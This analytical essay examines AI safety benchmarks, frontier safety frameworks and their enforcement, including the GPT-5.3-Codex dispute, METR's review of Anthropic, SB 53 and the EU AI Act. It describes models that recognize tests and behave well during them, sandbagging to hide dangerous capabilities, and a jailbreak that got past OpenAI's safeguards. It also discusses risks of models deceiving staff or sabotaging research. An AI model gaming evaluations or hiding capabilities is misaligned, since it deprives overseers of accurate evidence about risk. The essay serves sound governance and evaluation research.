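A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a higher official score on R-Judge than some models do. The score combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) by dividing twice their product by their sum. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives it a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored did worse, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

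A model can also look safe because it is too weak to complete harmful tasks. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the small model Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models. It was also the worst of the 18 at recognizing safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so Llama-3.1-8B may have ranked safest partly because it failed at tasks it attempted.

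A shared label is also a weak guide to what benchmarks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks for the same capability generally ranked models in a similar order, but benchmarks for refusal, for bias or for detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero. They could disagree without being badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several different things. Still, a good score on one refusal test is weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

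Benchmark scores can correlate with capability and still measure a real safety property, which is a good objection to the whole analysis. A model that gets better at spotting dangerous actions by other AI agents becomes a better monitor, even if the improvement came from general training. Ren and colleagues themselves say that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The source of the improvement matters little to someone deciding whether to use a model. The correlation matters more when a developer claims that its safety research produced the improvement, since a larger model might have scored just as well without that research.

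Researchers can check whether a safety benchmark measures something beyond capability by adjusting for capability. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With only 19 models, the estimate is rough (the range was 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the result supports that narrow property, not safety in general. Such correlations can also change as more models are tested. In the same study, a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks in the first seven models disappeared with 18 models.

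### Safety language used against regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use the language of safety to resist binding rules. They describe safety evaluations as rigorous when presenting their voluntary commitments, but as a young science when lawmakers propose regulation. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about a proposed California law that the field's immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the American government in 2023. On this view, funding research to mature the science weakens the case for a law by making the voluntary commitments look more credible. The paper does not claim that the evaluations are ineffective.

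But the two descriptions of the science can both be true. A test may be good enough to justify extra precautions at one company and still too unsettled to write into a statute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), prepared with help from over 100 experts, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, but also that waiting can leave society exposed. In his sentence, Amodei objected to prescriptive laws passed early, which is narrower than opposing all regulation. The statements that Yew and Judge quote show what companies argued, but not what lawmakers would have done without those arguments.

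Lawmakers in the EU and California have since built on the voluntary frameworks, which did not prevent binding law there. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting set criteria. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

But a law that enforces a company's own text lets the company write part of the requirement, as vendors did with the standards for locks. It may also encourage companies to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break. The European approach reduces this problem because the code sets criteria that the company does not choose.

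### When a model recognizes the test

Even a well-designed benchmark relies on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognize the test and behave well during it. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model passes 95% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. A pass is then almost five times as likely from the safe model. If the dangerous model recognizes the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes in all of those cases and in 20% of the rest, or 60% overall. A pass is then only about 1.6 times as likely from the safe model. If the dangerous model always recognizes the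 test, it always passes, so a pass is no evidence of safety.

A failure remains informative at higher rates of test recognition than a pass does. If the dangerous model recognizes the test half the time, it still fails 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the safe model, so a failure is eight times as likely from the dangerous one. Recognition doesn't distort the results if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes the test, but an evaluator who sees only the test results cannot check whether it does.

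The problem is particularly awkward for frontier safety frameworks, because many of their precautions take effect only when a test reveals a dangerous capability. A model might hide such a capability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer could then run every required test and report the results honestly without triggering the stronger safeguards.

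## How AI companies acted when safety commitments became costly

A company can follow a frontier safety framework with little sacrifice until a test reveals a dangerous capability. The company then has to add safeguards, hold back the model or explain why the rule does not apply. Several developers reached this point in 2025 and 2026, and outsiders could compare their actions with their promises.

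### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a High model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it applied the classification as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

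To guard against customers using the model to hack, OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to write a message that got past these safeguards on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

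The complaint against OpenAI concerned a different danger, that the model itself might deceive staff, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the High classification also required safeguards against this, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

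In its system card, OpenAI came close to conceding the factual part of the dispute. It monitored its own staff's use of the model only afterward, so the monitoring could reveal harm but not block it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal use. The dispute is therefore about whether the framework required such safeguards for this model.

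OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguards applied to "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". It wrote that it had meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's own account of the text supports its critics, because anyone who relied on the published rule would have expected the safeguards.

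Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours. This doesn't show that the model could sabotage a company's research, but it makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out with confidence.

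OpenAI applied the safeguards against hackers because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, but it left out the safeguards against the model itself even though it could not reliably measure the model's autonomy. The release may still have been safe, since OpenAI had no evidence that the model was inclined to do what those omitted safeguards were meant to prevent, and its monitoring suggested that it was not.

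California's attorney general, who can enforce such commitments under state law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. Either OpenAI's assurance that it complied was false, as the Midas Project's account implies, or, if OpenAI is right, its published rule did not describe its actual policy. Critics could make their case largely because OpenAI had disclosed the shortfall in its system card, so in this instance the card helped outsiders hold the company to account.

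The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other companies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

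Google had promised to evaluate any update that brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations covered the update, and later that it had run additional ones. If so, it may have kept its promise, which did not require it to publish the results, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

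### What outside reviewers thought

The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases are not a representative sample of how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is more systematic. Seven specialists in AI research and governance, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Unlike Stelling and colleagues' scoring of twelve frameworks, the index also covers test results, incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers.

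| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The institute gave the reviewers public documents, news reports and benchmark results from before June 3, 2026, along with answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew well, and the institute averaged the grades. It could not verify what companies wrote about themselves and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

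In its survey response, OpenAI disclosed a fact that bears on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute: outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". Outside testers therefore could not have warned the company before its staff began using the model widely, which is when a model inclined to sabotage could first do damage. No other company revealed how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI may have lost credit for its candor while companies that disclosed less kept theirs. The reviewers also criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that had endorsed the company's judgment on autonomy.

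The grades are informed opinions from reviewers who do not represent all sides of the debate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, the group whose lawyer criticized OpenAI. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls.

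Companies can also gain credit in parts of the index for visible gestures, such as completing the institute's survey or endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence. Four of the nine companies had no published framework, and reviewers gave them credit in that area only for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

### Weaker promises to pause

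According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all pledged to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and all have since weakened or dropped that pledge. Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid.

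Anthropic's reasons are the best documented. Its original policy required a pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The company dropped this requirement in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that it could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar reason. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

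In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a provision that allowed it to relax a safety requirement if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Some revisions are justified, such as when a threshold turns out to catch harmless models or a safeguard proves useless. The company can then point to evidence about the danger, which outsiders can examine. A revision is a retreat if the danger is the same and only the burden of following the rule has grown. Timing also matters, because a company that rewrites a rule before it knows which model will break it has less reason to bend the rule in its own favor. OpenAI published its clarification together with the model that needed it. Its conditions for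 responding to competitors are better on this point, because it set them out in advance and outsiders can check whether it makes the announcement.

By this standard Anthropic's change looks mostly like a retreat, since neither reason is evidence that the models had become less dangerous. But the argument from competition has some force for certain dangers. A pause by one company does little to stop criminals from using AI to build weapons once a rival sells an equally capable model. It does, however, remove the risk that the company's own model will escape its control, whatever rivals do. A blanket exception for competition doesn't distinguish between these risks.

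Karnofsky's argument is a version of Anderson's point about who pays the assessor. A company that would lose a lot of money by finding a dangerous capability has an incentive not to find one, and a stricter penalty makes it more tempting to certify falsely that a model is safe. Dropping the commitment to pause reduces that pressure. Letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would also reduce it while keeping the commitment, though the company would still bear the cost of pausing while its competitors continued.

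Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause. But as the Future of Life Institute notes, they would take part only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The two companies have not defined what would trigger such a pause or who would make that judgment.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine one of its threshold judgments in unusual detail. The threshold, set in its policy, is for dramatically faster research due to AI. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, to meet it Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than more computing power or other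 inputs.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

In its next public assessment, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.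 The public statement was defensible, but a reader could not have known how close the company was to doubling its pace.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic shared information including the computing power used in training, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

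METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two, so it is hard to be confident that it had not.

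METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable when the subject is how to speed up AI research, but the redactions prevent other experts from checking METR's judgment, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

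METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing important evidence that it could not discuss. The terms of an earlier review were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, although it removed nothing.

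Anthropic changed its public position that same month. In the week of METR's report, it said in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The order of events does not show that METR's report caused the change, since Anthropic had its own data and securities law gave it separate reasons to disclose. METR's work gave the public a second opinion from people who had seen the evidence, something readers of the August report did not have. Whether declaring that a threshold has been met reduces risk depends on the precautions that follow.

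### What the law adds

METR had access only because Anthropic agreed to give it. SB 53, the California law that made published frameworks compulsory, took effect in January 2026. According to Brookings, large developers must follow their frameworks and review them every year. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that every three months, developers must normally send a state agency any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and that they may not make materially misleading statements about their compliance.

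*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes California's SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to check. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.) But the law does not provide for routine inspection. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

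SB 53 could therefore deter false certificates, at least where someone inside the company is willing to talk or a document reveals the falsehood, as in the OpenAI dispute. It does much less to prevent wrong requirements, because each company writes its own. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with the law shortly before it took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers. Anthropic could then drop its promise to pause from the voluntary policy without changing the framework that California enforces. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that framework would probably find that it complied.

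California may soon have more such auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor has signed two more bills, one on how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law and one that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Those standards will matter a lot if developers choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

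The European Commission has stronger powers than California. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

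The Commission can test a model directly instead of waiting for a whistleblower, which makes false certificates riskier for the developer. The Commission can also address some wrong requirements by demanding precautions the developer did not choose. But it still needs to know what to test for, and a model that recognizes the Commission's tests could mislead it as easily as it misleads the developer.

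Neither law does much to keep compliance work from displacing safety work, and both add paperwork that safety staff may have to produce. California slightly reduces the extra work by accepting the system cards that developers already publish, if they contain the required information. Neither regulator has to find out what work safety teams dropped to write their reports.
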